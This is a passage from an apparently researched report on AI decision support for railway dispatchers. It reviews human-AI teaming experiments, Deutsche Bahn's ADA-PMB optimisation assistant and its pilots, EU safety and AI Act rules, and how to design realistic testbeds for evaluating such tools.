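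A small interview study by members of the same group supports part of this approach. In *Up-skilling human expertise with AI*, Zinsli, Hamouche and Wäfler held five two-hour interviews about a dispatching scenario, but they do not specify whether the scenario was on a railway. Novices relied more on formal procedures, and experts more on knowledge they found hard to put into words. The researchers conclude that novices need guidance and examples, while experts gain more from counterarguments than from advice. This fits Miller's proposal that a program should give evidence for and against a person's own idea. But nobody in the study used an AI tool that gave counterarguments, and interviews can only suggest what would help.

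### Faster decisions in a process plant

None of the recent rail studies compared situation awareness with and without AI advice. The nearest substitute is an experiment with 47 participants in a simulated chemical plant, described in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024). Each participant handled three faults in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. One group had on-screen procedures for every alarm. The other had the same procedures plus an AI panel that named the probable cause and suggested what to do, sometimes before the alarm went off. For some controls, the panel suggested an exact setting.

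The group with the AI panel reacted sooner and resolved the faults faster. Its members had fewer alarms, followed the operating instructions more accurately and reported a lower workload. But both groups were about equally good at bringing the plant back under control, and the group without AI had the better overall performance score.

That last result is difficult to interpret because the researchers define overall performance as recovery time in one place and as how correctly participants stabilised the plant in another. The AI group did better on recovery time. The findings on situation awareness also conflict. The researchers report an increase with AI in the abstract, but in the detailed results the AI group scored lower on both questionnaires. The detailed results are the better guide because they name the measures, but the analysis was exploratory and averaged each person's results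 across three quite different faults.

If the lower scores are real, they would fit the concern that people follow a process less closely when they get instructions from a program. Eye tracking gives this concern some support, since participants with the AI panel looked more at its suggestions than at the written procedures during critical alarms.

The averages also hide large differences between individuals. Some participants used only the AI's suggested steps, some combined them with its exact settings, some kept to the written procedures, and others checked the AI's suggestions against those procedures. Balfe and colleagues saw similar variety among British signallers. The result of a trial with four or five dispatchers could therefore depend heavily on who takes part.

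Other process-industry results are more favourable. Abbas and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 graduate students with training in nuclear plant operation used a tool to identify the right emergency procedure. They made 25 per cent fewer errors and decided 25 per cent faster. However, choosing a procedure from a known list has a correct answer, so it is more like recognising a fault than deciding which train should wait. Workload was lower and decisions were faster in several of these studies, but the effect on situation awareness in a railway control room remains unknown.

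### When the advice is wrong

In the plant experiment, the researchers treated the AI's exact settings as the best possible, so they could not learn what happens when the advice is bad. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, varied how often the AI's advice was right. They recruited members of the public in the United States online. After training and practice, each participant made ten decisions about whether a probe should land on Mars.

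Participants first looked at charts of the planned landing and made their own choice. Then they saw the AI's recommendation and could change their minds. Some groups also received information about the surroundings beforehand, such as the positions of navigation satellites and dust storms. In the first experiment, with 90 people, the AI was always right. In the second, with another 90, it was right in 60 per cent of cases and failed under particular weather conditions. No participant saw a good AI get worse, so the experiments do not show how people respond when a familiar system starts to fail.

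With the perfect AI, people who had no information about the surroundings gave the same answer as the AI 60 to 85 per cent of the time before they saw its recommendation. With the information, people gave the same answer 80 to 95 per cent of the time. After seeing the recommendation, all groups agreed with it about 90 per cent of the time. People who knew less about the situation changed their minds more often, which helped them because the AI was always right.

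The same willingness to change caused errors in the second experiment. When the AI was wrong, participants with information about the surroundings accepted its advice less often than those without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Even the groups with the most information ended up agreeing with roughly 40 per cent of the wrong recommendations. Some participants had probably made the same mistake before they saw the AI's answer, so the figure does not measure persuasion alone.

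Participants who had the information reported more effort and mental demand. They also had as much time as they wanted, whereas a dispatcher with three minutes left before a train reaches the loop may not be able to study anything extra. But dispatchers know their lines far better than the volunteers knew Mars landings, so they may be better at recognising bad advice.

The result suggests that a dispatcher's screen should show the conditions under which the program tends to fail, as well as its proposal. Seeing the weather helped participants because the AI's errors depended on it. For a rescheduling program that fails when a locomotive loses power, the equivalent information is the driver's phone call reporting the loss. The evidence comes from a single experiment with laypeople, with only about 15 participants for each combination of information and charts.

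### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This loss appeared mainly in tasks where people had to choose between options, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

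The outcome also depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. Teams tended to outperform both when the people were better, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. For example, if dispatchers alone are right in 80 of 100 conflicts and a program alone in 90, a team that is right in 86 makes six more good decisions than the dispatchers but four fewer than the program.

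AI systems have improved much since those experiments, so the averages are out of date. We cannot update them from the later rail studies, because each lacks at least one of the three results needed: how people perform alone, how the system performs alone, and how both perform together.

| Study | People without the system | System alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liebhold, one dispatcher | Yes | Yes | No |
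| Swedish decision aid in Europe's Rail, four dispatchers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dressler and colleagues, seven teams | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ließner and colleagues, no participants | No | Yes | No |
| Abbas and colleagues, 47 participants | Yes | No | Yes |
| Srivastava and colleagues, 90 participants in each experiment | Yes, in their first choice | Yes, by design | Yes |

The Mars experiments, which have all three, roughly match the older pattern. People who worked with an AI that was always right were themselves right only about 90 per cent of the time. When the AI was right in 60 per cent of cases, people did better than the AI. If they accepted all of its right advice and 40 per cent of its wrong advice, they would be right in 84 per cent of cases (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60). In the first experiment, people with the same information had made the right first choice 80 to 95 per cent of the time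 without any advice, so the weaker AI may have added nothing to what well-informed people could do alone.

Even a dispatcher who does no better than the program alone is needed to take over when the program or the signalling fails. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people keep that ability. The Dutch teams worked with automated trains for one afternoon, the Swedish dispatchers used their tool for two hours each, and the plant operators had less than an hour in total.

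## How does an assistant get from the laboratory into a working control room?

German dispatchers have worked with ADA-PMB, DB InfraGO's dispatching assistant, for far longer than any of these experiments lasted. The first pilot began in 2020 in the control centre of the Berlin S-Bahn, the city's suburban railway. The pilots show that the program can turn live data into usable plans within a minute, but also that dispatchers often don't use its advice in the busiest moments, because acting on it requires them to use a second window and make a phone call.

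*Automatische Dispositionsunterstützung mit ADA-PMB* (Richta, Rittner and Große, 2022) describes a predecessor of ADA-PMB that resolved conflicts two trains at a time, using rules that dispatching experts had helped to write. The control centres tested it for a year in 2011 and 2012 and it proved useful, but the company never adopted it for dispatching. *Automatic conflict detection and decision support for optimal usage of railway infrastructure* (Makkinga and Metselaar, 2000) reports that a similar aid met expectations when traffic supervisors used it at a Dutch pilot site in 1999. Railways have been running promising pilots for more than 25 years, so a good pilot is weak evidence that a tool will enter regular service.

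### From live data to a recommendation

ADA-PMB starts with a snapshot of the traffic. The control centre supplies the track layout, closures, the timetable, the trains' reported positions and the routes the interlocking has already set. The program then lists the routes each train could take and the ways it could run along them. Between two main signals, for example, a train may pass through at full speed, brake to a halt or start from a standstill. In a simple case that Zieger and Richta describe, such combinations produce ten speed profiles for one stretch of track.

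A commercial optimiser called Gurobi chooses a route and speed profile for every train, and the order of trains on every section. It has 60 seconds to search for the plan with the smallest total delay at customer stops, taking the trains' priorities into account. A train at 160 kilometres per hour covers 2.7 kilometres in that time, so the program compares the finished plan with the current situation and tries to adapt it before recommending anything to the dispatcher.

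The optimiser may not have time to find the best possible plan. It also calculates a lower bound, which is a total delay that no plan can beat, and measures how far its own plan is from that bound:

gap = (delay in the best plan found − lower bound) ÷ delay in the best plan found

ADA-PMB uses a plan only if the gap is 10 per cent or less. If the plan causes 100 minutes of delay and the bound is 92, the gap is 8 per cent and the plan passes. If the bound is 85, the gap is 15 per cent and the program discards the plan, even though 100 minutes may be the best anyone could achieve. Zieger and Richta's example of a quality target is that at least 90 per cent of runs in peak traffic should meet the 10 per cent limit. A program that only just met this target would produce no new plan in one peak-time run out of ten.

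The proof covers only what is in the snapshot, so it would not protect against the unrecorded locomotive fault in the freight train example.

Machine learning only speeds up the search. The optimiser can use hints, which are suggested values that it does not have to keep. Some come from the previous plan, since traffic changes little between runs. For trains without a usable earlier value, a model trained on past optimisation results predicts the speed profile. In slides for a railway technology colloquium, Richta (2025), who heads the development team, puts the gain at up to about 10 per cent. The team also tested a model that predicts whether two trains should swap places, but it brought no significant improvement and is not in use.

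### Why the core is not a learning program

The first reason is DB InfraGO's duty to treat all train operators alike. A program that learned from past decisions might repeat an old preference for one operator, and nobody could identify the rule responsible. An optimisation model has a written objective and limits, so DB InfraGO could disclose how ADA-PMB works to the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator. Richta (2025), in *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb*, considers this agreement with the regulator essential for using the tool more widely.

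The second reason is that a learning program does not normally supply a lower bound against which to prove the quality of its solution. Programs that follow fixed rules have the same weakness, and they tend to solve one conflict in a way that creates another further along the line.

An open method can still produce unequal results. A freight train may cross a whole area without a customer stop, so its delay could count for little unless the model also values when it leaves. The 10 per cent limit also allows unequal results. With a lower bound of 92 minutes, plans with 100 and 102 minutes of delay both pass, even if one favours the express operator and the other the freight operator. A learned hint could lead the optimiser to one of them first. The regulator would therefore need to compare each company's delay as well as read the model. According to Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO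 embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*, Richta told a conference in November 2025 that the regulator rigorously checks for bias towards Deutsche Bahn's trains.

### The pilot areas

Computing time grows faster than the size of the area, so DB InfraGO runs a separate copy of the program for each part of the network. The plans can then conflict at the boundaries. For example, the plan for one area might let an express overtake a regional train just before both enter the next area, which has a single-track line. If the second copy has not received this change, its plan still puts the regional train first and may keep an oncoming train waiting for both. Each copy therefore sends trains' expected arrival times to the neighbouring copy, but only in the direction of travel. It may take several runs before the plans on both sides settle, and during that time dispatchers could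 see advice that changes from one minute to the next.

In May 2025, Zieger and Richta listed six active areas with between 500 and 2,200 train journeys a day, but did not say where they were. Two carried only urban trains and the rest had mixed traffic. Richta named the pilots in slides from September, and the first six rows of the table below match the earlier figures.

| Area | Start | Train journeys per day |
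|---|---|---|
| Berlin S-Bahn | 2020, extended in May 2024 | More than 1,800 |
| Frankfurt–Hanau | November 2022 | About 500 |
| Stuttgart–Plochingen | April 2023 | About 950 |
| Frankfurt–Riedstadt-Goddelau | July 2023 | More than 2,200 |
| Munich S-Bahn, central section | October 2023 | About 900 |
| Munich S-Bahn, two branches | February 2024 | About 500 |
| Löhne–Bad Bentheim | October 2024 | More than 760 |
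| Munich–Lindau | March 2025 | Not stated |
| Hanau–Flieden | May 2025 | About 500 |

The Berlin pilot had ended by September 2025, although in 2022 the team had planned to keep the tool there if the pilot succeeded. Richta gives no reason for the ending. In November 2025, Railway Gazette International listed four active regions: the Frankfurt area, Munich–Lindau, Stuttgart–Plochingen and North Rhine-Westphalia.

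### Does the advice reduce delays?

The main published figure comes from Frankfurt, where DB InfraGO examined advice about which train should go first where lines merge. The trains ran in the suggested order 7,183 times (70 per cent of cases) and in a different order 3,048 times. When they ran in the suggested order, they did about 100 seconds better against the timetable on average. The effect varied widely between locations, and was largest at Hanau West and weak at Frankfurt's main station.

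*KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (Richta and Deutsch, 2024) already contains the same two figures, 70 per cent and 100 seconds. A German government and industry task force has since cited an improvement of "up to" 100 seconds as proven (Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn, 2026). All three sources probably refer to one analysis of one type of advice in one region, completed by early 2024.

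This comparison cannot show that the advice caused the improvement. A dispatcher may choose the suggested order without reading the suggestion. Dispatchers may also follow advice more often in light traffic, when trains lose less time anyway. Suppose the advice has no effect. Out of 1,000 merges, 800 happen in light traffic, where trains lose no time, and 200 in heavy traffic, where they lose 260 seconds. Dispatchers follow the advice in 80 per cent of the light-traffic merges and 30 per cent of the heavy-traffic ones, or 70 per cent overall. Trains that run as suggested would then lose 22 seconds on average and the others 121, so the advice would appear to save 99 seconds.

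These numbers are invented, and the real analysis may have allowed for traffic density, but Richta does not say whether it did. DB InfraGO could settle the question by showing the advice only in randomly chosen shifts and comparing all the trains in both kinds of shift, including trains whose dispatchers ignored the advice.

### Advice that comes at the wrong moment

Each recommendation currently appears as a tile in a separate window. The tile shows the place, the trains, the suggested action and a countdown of the time left to reach the signaller. The most urgent tile is at the top.

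A dispatcher has time to check a tile and phone the signaller when there is only one conflict. But if four tiles appear together, each with five minutes left and each taking two minutes to deal with, the dispatcher can finish only two before the others expire. This would help to explain why advice goes unused at the busiest moments.

A simulator that carries out the program's plan automatically would not have revealed this problem. The tool's feedback buttons, which let dispatchers anonymously give a thumbs up or thumbs down, would not have revealed it either, because a dispatcher with no time to make the call probably has no time to rate the advice.

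In the planned replacement, a warning symbol appears next to the trains on the dispatcher's main screen. When the dispatcher clicks it, the screen shows the proposed solution, such as an overtaking, with buttons to accept or reject it. If the dispatcher accepts, the proposal goes to the signaller's screen, and the signaller also accepts or rejects it. They need to talk only if they disagree.

This should save a lot of time, but it also removes a conversation in which one of them might have mentioned information the program did not have. A signaller who has heard about the freight locomotive can still reject the proposal, but has to realise that the dispatcher has not heard. The second approval may also be less independent than it looks, since the signaller sees that a colleague has already agreed.

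### Progress since May 2025

The change depended on a new dispatching system for the whole network. This system went live at the end of June 2025, according to an article by Josefin Sindl and Thorsten Schnick of DB InfraGO in the same issue of the journal *Deine Bahn* as the second part of Richta's article. That summer, signallers on the Munich–Lindau line became the first to use ADA-PMB on stretches that no dispatcher monitors.

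The schedule for integration has since moved slightly. In November 2025, Richta expected the advice to appear on dispatchers' main screens by December 2026 and the full digital process to work by the end of 2027. The task force's report of March 2026 gives early 2027 for the first of these. It also calls for:

- at least ten pilot lines during 2026;
- a rollout in stages from early 2027, on roughly ten to twenty sections of line, with the regulator monitoring it;
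- network connections and traffic displays in outlying signal boxes;
- training for users, which DB InfraGO and the train operators would provide together.

Very little of the work of getting an assistant into a control room concerns the algorithm. Richta cites a rule of thumb that computing infrastructure and organisational change take 95 per cent of the resources in such projects, and developing the model takes 5 per cent. Older railway systems are particularly difficult to work with, because staff sometimes use data fields differently from how the documentation describes them.

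### Deutsche Bahn's learning-based tools

Deutsche Bahn also uses reinforcement learning in working control rooms, but on the train operator's side. Its regional subsidiary DB Regio has a tool called KI Dispo. According to Richta and Deutsch, it suggests measures to DB Regio's own dispatchers and shows the likely effects up to an hour ahead. The dispatcher keeps full authority.

DB Regio's dispatchers look after their own company's trains and passengers, while DB InfraGO decides which company's train goes first. DB Regio therefore does not have to prove that it treats companies neutrally, and KI Dispo's success does not refute Richta's case for optimisation.

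The published benefit is hard to judge. RAILTARGET's *AI to Revolutionize Rail Operations in Germany*, which covers a 2023 expansion of the programme, reports 58,000 minutes of avoided delay in the previous year on the Stuttgart, Rhine-Main and Munich networks. That is about 159 minutes a day. Even if the entire saving had been on the central section of the Munich S-Bahn, it would be less than 11 seconds for each of the roughly 900 daily trains. The figure also depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the tool, and the announcement does not say how the company made that estimate. Deutsche Bahn planned to add Berlin and Hamburg, but in August 2025 Richta named only Stuttgart and Munich as places where dispatchers use the tool.

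The two kinds of tool may soon affect each other. The task force wants ADA-PMB to include a negotiation component that takes train operators' proposals into account. An operator with a program like KI Dispo could send many well-prepared proposals, while a small freight company might send none. DB InfraGO would then have to show that the larger company gains no advantage from sending more.

A more ambitious project would give a learning program direct control. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a traffic management system that Deutsche Bahn's digitalisation programme plans to use in Stuttgart from 2029. It would control S-Bahn trains that drive automatically with a driver on board. Digitale Schiene Deutschland argues that the computing time of traditional optimisation can grow exponentially as traffic gets denser, whereas a trained model can compute decisions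 for all the trains in parallel. Zieger and Richta's objection still applies where several companies share the track, so the project would have to show through test results that the system treats them equally. The group is still working on learning programs that only advise. In January 2026, Roman Ließner of Deutsche Bahn gave a lecture on such programs, TU Dresden's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decision Support in Railway Operations* (2026).

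### Demonstrations in Sweden and a live system in Italy

The tools shown in Borlänge, Sweden, on 27 May 2026 are further from regular service. They include programs that propose or carry out measures by themselves and interfaces based on language models. Europe's Rail's *Artificial Intelligence and Automation Take Centre Stage at the Real-Time Intelligence Event* (2026) says the programs greatly reduce dispatchers' workload but gives no measurements. The four-dispatcher trial described earlier was also presented at the event.

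Europe's Rail aimed for readiness levels of 4 to 5 out of 9 in its work on automatic decisions and conflict resolution, which roughly means technology that works in a laboratory or a realistic test environment. Some of the demonstrations dealt with the integration work that has occupied DB InfraGO. In one of Europe's Rail's *RTI posters* (2026), Alstom reports connecting a prototype communication platform to the kind of timetable and traffic control systems railways already use, with real data from the Danish network. The connection supported all the intended functions in both normal and disrupted traffic.

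Two Italian stations have had automatic dispatching for much longer. *An optimized, automatic TMS in operations in Roma Tiburtina and Monfalcone stations* describes a system whose first version went live in February 2014. The system runs two independent programs for redundancy and safety, one using rules of thumb and the other exact optimisation. In tests on real cases, both found good or optimal solutions in less than a second.

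A station is a much smaller problem than a corridor with 2,200 trains a day, which helps explain the speed. Running two programs protects against programming errors more than against bad data. If each program made a mistake in one case in 1,000, and the mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in one case in a million. But if both received the same wrong train position, they could easily make the same mistake.

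### From replay to limited authority

A railway can introduce an assistant in four steps, each of which answers a question that the previous one cannot.

| Step | What happens | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The program plans for recorded days | It finds good plans for real traffic, including rare disruptions |
| Shadow operation | The program runs on live data and nobody acts on its output | It copes with late, missing and contradictory data |
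| Advice | Staff see the output and decide | People can use it, and trains run better when they do |
| Limited authority | The program carries out certain decisions itself | It works when nobody filters out its mistakes |

Replay depends on the simulator that calculates what would have happened under a different plan. The railway should first enter the dispatchers' actual decisions and check whether the simulator reproduces the delays that occurred. If the real day had 500 minutes of delay and the simulator produces 620, a claimed saving of 80 minutes is smaller than the simulator's 120-minute error. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) does this kind of checking for KI Dispo. DLR's *Spurplan-4* describes how researchers compare the simulation with recorded train movements. They also look for deadlocks after the AI has intervened.

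Shadow operation tests the data supply. A program that runs once a minute makes 1,440 plans a day, so technical faults show up quickly. The railway can count how many runs finish in time, how often the advice is out of date when it appears, and how often the next run reverses it. Finding the obvious mistakes before dispatchers see them also protects their trust. Richta warns that people often expect too much of an algorithm and then lose all confidence after its first mistake.

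Shadow operation cannot show what the advice would have achieved. Once a dispatcher sends the freight train ahead, nobody learns whether the locomotive would have stalled if the program's plan to hold it had been followed. The railway has to go back to simulation to find out. Shadow operation also doesn't affect the dispatchers, so it can't be used to study over-reliance or workload.

ADA-PMB's separate window turned out to be a problem at the advice step. A railway should stay at this step long enough to include bad days as well as normal ones, and should record which advice staff saw, which they accepted and which expired before they could respond. Under DB InfraGO's published plans for 2027, ADA-PMB stays at this step, since a dispatcher or signaller still has to accept each recommendation.

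When the assistant is first given limited authority, the railway could start with decisions that are easy to reverse, such as choosing between two equivalent platforms at one station. The railway should decide in advance which results would return the assistant to only giving advice. Success with platforms would not show that the assistant can be trusted with cancellations. Staff also have to be able to work without the assistant. Richta recommends checking in each case whether the railway needs a fallback that does not depend on AI, with people qualified to use it.

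### Which safety rules apply

The EU's common safety method for risk assessment, Regulation 402/2013, covers technical, operational and organisational changes on the railways. The railway first decides whether a change affects safety. If it does, the railway judges whether the change is significant by considering how serious a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, how well staff can monitor and reverse it, and how it combines with other recent changes.

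For a significant change, the railway has to identify the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable. It can show this by applying recognised rules, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. An independent body then assesses the work. If the change is not significant, the railway mainly has to document why.

When judging how serious a failure could be, the railway may consider safety barriers outside the system. This is the main reason the requirements for advice are lighter. When the interlocking works, the expected result of bad advice is a delay.

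The EN 50126 standards set out how engineers manage safety and reliability from the first concept until a system goes out of use. Related standards cover signalling electronics (EN 50129) and software (EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023). The standards grade safety functions by integrity level. At the highest level, common for interlockings, a function must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. To demonstrate this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 34,000 years of operation without a dangerous failure, so they have to show it through the design instead. This is very difficult for a large neural network. Keeping the AI outside the interlocking avoids the problem and lets developers change the AI without proving the interlocking safe again.

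### How the AI Act reaches railways

Under the EU AI Act, an assistant for power-grid operators could face duties that a similar assistant for rail dispatchers does not. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but it does not list rail traffic. The Act covers railways through Section B of Annex I, which names the directive on rail interoperability. Most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to AI in products under that section. Instead, the European Commission has to take those duties into account when it writes new rules under the rail directive.

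Both routes depend on whether the system is a safety component, meaning that it performs a safety function or that its failure would endanger people or property. A program that can only cause delays does not meet this definition.

ADA-PMB's core may not even count as AI under the Act. Richta's slides classify optimisation as AI, citing an annex of the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the final Act dropped that annex and defines AI by its ability to infer how to produce an output. Commission guidelines from 2025 exclude some systems that merely speed up established optimisation methods. A dispatching program trained by reinforcement learning would almost certainly count as AI.

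An assistant could also count as high-risk because of how it uses data about its users. Annex III covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, which could include the "mirroring" of dispatchers' habits that AI4REALNET researchers have proposed. ADA-PMB's anonymous feedback buttons are much less likely to raise this issue.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirement that staff understand the AI they use began to apply on 2 February 2025. Under the original text, most of the Act, including the rules for Annex III uses, was to apply from 2 August 2026, and the rules for high-risk AI in products under Annex I from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to no later than December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I. Railways should therefore check the current text before planning around the original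 dates.

### Why advice can still affect safety

The case for lighter rules depends on the interlocking catching every dangerous mistake. Richta told Railway Gazette International that hard-wired protocols in the signalling centres ensure that dispatchers and signallers can never authorise an unsafe movement. This describes normal operation well, but the signaller at Bad Aibling was able to bypass the interlocking.

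The Munich–Lindau pilot comes closest to that situation. On parts of the line, the signaller is also the dispatcher, so one person receives the recommendation, decides on it, makes the safety check and authorises the train to move. The planned second approval does not exist there. ADA-PMB also has a new type of recommendation for this line that changes where two trains meet on single track. The Bad Aibling accident began with a signaller's mistaken belief about where two trains would meet. If a tool changes meeting points more often, signallers have more opportunities to mix them up. The tool could also prevent such errors by showing clearly where the next trains will meet. Richta's slides include no measurement of either effect.

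Plans can affect safety in normal operation too. Goverde describes a continuously updated traffic plan that sets each train's route, times and order, and coordinates signallers, drivers, automatic route setting and automatic train operation. The interlocking checks each request, but the plan determines which requests it receives. If a poor plan doubled how often trains approach red signals, drivers would have twice as many chances to pass one by mistake.

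Defenders of the tool can answer that dispatchers already make such plans and that phone calls also distract signallers. A plan without conflicts should bring fewer trains to a red signal than a hurried human decision would. The fair comparison is therefore with today's practice, and the assistant may well perform better in a staffed control centre.

The result could be different for a signaller working alone with older equipment. The common safety method also covers operational changes, so a railway can assess these two uses separately even though the software is the same. The railway could also suppress recommendations for any section in degraded operation, so that nobody has to consider a new train order while checking by hand that the line is clear.

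## How should a testbed for dispatchers and AI be designed?

A railway can test most claims about a dispatching assistant before the tool reaches a working control room, but the claim has to be specific. "The AI helps dispatchers" is too vague to test. Researchers could show to be false the claim that "during a disruption, dispatchers on this line reject at least nine in ten of the assistant's wrong recommendations, if they have the information to recognise them." What the testbed needs depends on the claim. This one needs traffic that moves in real time, some wrong advice, a way for the information to reach the dispatcher, and participants who know the line.

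| Claim | What the testbed needs | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The program's plans cause less delay than today's decisions | Recorded traffic and decisions, accurate running times | Participants, screens, telephones |
| Dispatchers understand the advice | Sketches of the screen, a few working dispatchers | Moving trains, a finished algorithm |
| Busy dispatchers reject wrong advice | Real-time traffic, telephone calls, planted faults, working dispatchers | Exact braking curves, the look of the control room |
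| Dispatchers keep their skills | Months of use, tests without the AI, a comparison group | A purpose-built simulator, if a training simulator is available |

*Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (Asiala, McCarthy and Huang, 2023) describes a game called MazeWorld. Its developers listed the teamwork skills they wanted to measure, decided which behaviour would reveal each skill, and then designed the game so that players had to show that behaviour. In a test of a dispatching assistant, the behaviour might be the dispatcher calling the signaller to order a different sequence of trains. The scenario must then contain a better sequence and give the dispatcher enough time to order it, or even an excellent dispatcher cannot show the skill.

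### How realistic does the simulator have to be?

Fidelity is how closely a testbed matches the real work in the respects that matter to the question. Asiala and colleagues sort testbeds by how much the team members depend on one another, how closely the task resembles the real job, and how sophisticated the AI can be. They suggest that basic research on trust needs only a moderately realistic task, while evaluating a specific tool for a specific job may require a testbed that rates high on all three.

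*Assessing Gaming Simulation Validity for Training Traffic Controllers* (Van Lankveld, Sehic and colleagues, 2016) concludes that a simulation can be valid without maximum fidelity. In this Dutch study, 22 ProRail traffic controllers worked for an hour in a simulation of Utrecht Central station as it would be after ProRail had removed 66 of its 250 switches. On a five-point scale, the controllers gave 4.2 to the statement that the scenario resembled real life, but only 2.8 to the statement that the trains reacted normally. The researchers had designed the simulation themselves and ProRail paid for half of the research, so they had an interest in a good result, which they disclosed.

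The simulation had no working telephone and left out the safety actions that controllers take when something fails. Neither omission mattered much in this scenario, which had only light delays. But in a test of disruptions, the lack of a telephone would hide the main problem with ADA-PMB, which is that users often have no time to make the call. The Utrecht controllers noticed that the safety tasks were missing and still found the simulation fairly realistic. Participants' ratings of realism are therefore weak evidence that a testbed includes everything needed to test a particular claim.

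Predictive validity, which means that results in the simulator match what happens in reality, is better evidence. Van Lankveld and colleagues did not test it because, following earlier work, they considered it necessary for research simulations but not for training. A testbed for AI assistants is a research simulation, so by that standard it needs predictive validity. Its developers could check this by trying to reproduce a known result, such as dispatchers not using ADA-PMB's advice at the busiest moments. If dispatchers in a testbed with the same separate window followed most of the advice in a simulated rush hour, the testbed would be too easy, and a good result for the new integrated screen would be weak evidence that it works in practice.

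Someone has to plan time for this check. In *That train has already left the station!*, a paper about a simulator for railway safety research, Naweed and Balakrishnan write that the technical work of commissioning and acceptance easily overwhelms such evaluations.

### What paper and cardboard can do

In 2002, ergonomists used much simpler equipment to plan a new signal box in Lincoln, England, that would replace three old ones. *How Useful Are Cardboard Mock-Ups?* (Marshall and Murphy, 2017) describes how two signalling managers moved paper trains across a track diagram to act out a busy 15 minutes. When they repeated the exercise minute by minute, they found a conflict between two trains at 10:20 that they had missed before. They also ruled out running the box with one signaller.

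The team then built a full-size cardboard model of the box. Two managers acted as signallers for a busy hour while the ergonomists moved the train markers once a minute. The workload ratings were broadly consistent with those from the paper exercise, and everyone agreed that two signallers could run the box. Marshall and Murphy acknowledge that three participants are too few for statistics. The managers predicted that most equipment failures would push workload to 9 or higher on a ten-point scale, partly because of all the calls, but the cardboard trial did not include a failure.

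Paper is therefore useful for finding conflicts in a scenario and discarding bad screen layouts, but poorly suited to measuring whether dispatchers notice wrong advice under pressure, because the trains move only when somebody moves them. ProRail uses its tools in a similar order. According to *Balancing organizational and academic research* (2019), it uses computer simulation early in a design, then refines the design with operators in a simulation before putting it into operation.

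Researchers who are unsure whether a simple simulator is good enough can run part of the study in a more realistic setting as well. *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (2024) reports such a comparison, in which some people assembled structures with a robot in a laboratory and others did so on a computer. A railway could give a few dispatchers comparable disruptions in Flatland and in a detailed training simulator. If they accepted much the same advice in both, the remaining sessions could run in Flatland, which is cheaper.

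### What existing testbeds offer

Railways can build on existing testbeds, but few of these resemble a control room. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Human-Agent Teaming Testbeds* (Chung, Holder and colleagues, 2026) examined 103 testbeds from 235 studies. Michigan Engineering's *A common language to describe and assess human-agent teams* (2025) reports that 58 of them paired one person with one AI agent or robot, and only 8 had several of each. A dispatcher works with signallers, drivers and neighbouring dispatchers, so a one-to-one testbed leaves out most of the people whose calls compete with the AI for the dispatcher's attention.

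The review describes each testbed by ten attributes, including who leads, who can talk to whom, through which medium and how long the team exists. Designers of a railway testbed can use the list to check that it is realistic. For example, filling in "communication direction" will help them notice if their simulated signaller can receive orders but, unlike a real one, cannot phone back.

The wider human-AI literature also has little to do with railways. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 studies with human participants. Gaming and entertainment accounted for 19 per cent of the studies, and transport and driving for 3 per cent. The transport examples they discuss involve cars and ships. They did not grade the quality of the studies, so their review is more useful for seeing what has been studied than for judging how large any effect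 is.

*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have used most of these testbeds only once or twice. It proposes modular testbeds in which other researchers can swap the task, the team or the AI. One example is a simulated warehouse where researchers can set a robot's reliability to 100 or 70 per cent and choose how it responds after a mistake. A dispatching testbed built this way would let two railways test different assistants on the same disruptions with the same measures.

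### Choosing and hiding the scenarios

The testers, not the developers, should choose the scenarios. They can draw routine conflicts at random from the railway's records and rare ones from its incident reports. They should also include situations unlike anything in the program's training data, such as a new timetable or the closure of a junction that had always been open. They need a list of the training data to construct these situations.

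The developers should not see the final scenarios before the test. *Graph learning-assisted logic-based Benders decomposition for distributionally robust in-station train rescheduling* (2026) splits 141 published dispatching problems in a common way, with 85 for training a neural network, 28 for checking it during development and 28 for the test. Every method started from the same traffic situation with the same computing budget, and the time the network needed counted towards that budget. Because all 141 problems come from one station with five platform tracks, the test can show how the method handles new traffic there, but not whether it would work at another station.

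Scenarios also have to stay hidden from the dispatchers before the test, but dispatchers may hear about them from colleagues. Testers can prepare several versions of each disruption with different train numbers, times and platforms, so that a hint about "the freight train at the loop" doesn't give away the answer.

### Real time and real calls

The simulation should run in real time, without pausing while the dispatcher thinks. Someone in another room should play the drivers and signallers from a script. In the freight train example, the driver could ring at 10:02 to report that the locomotive is losing power, while the dispatcher handles a platform change elsewhere. The dispatcher has to decide by 10:07. The person playing the driver answers questions truthfully but does not mention the climb or the loop, because the test is whether the dispatcher makes that connection.

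Orders to signallers should also take as long as they do in reality, including the phone call.

### Who should take part, and how much training do they need?

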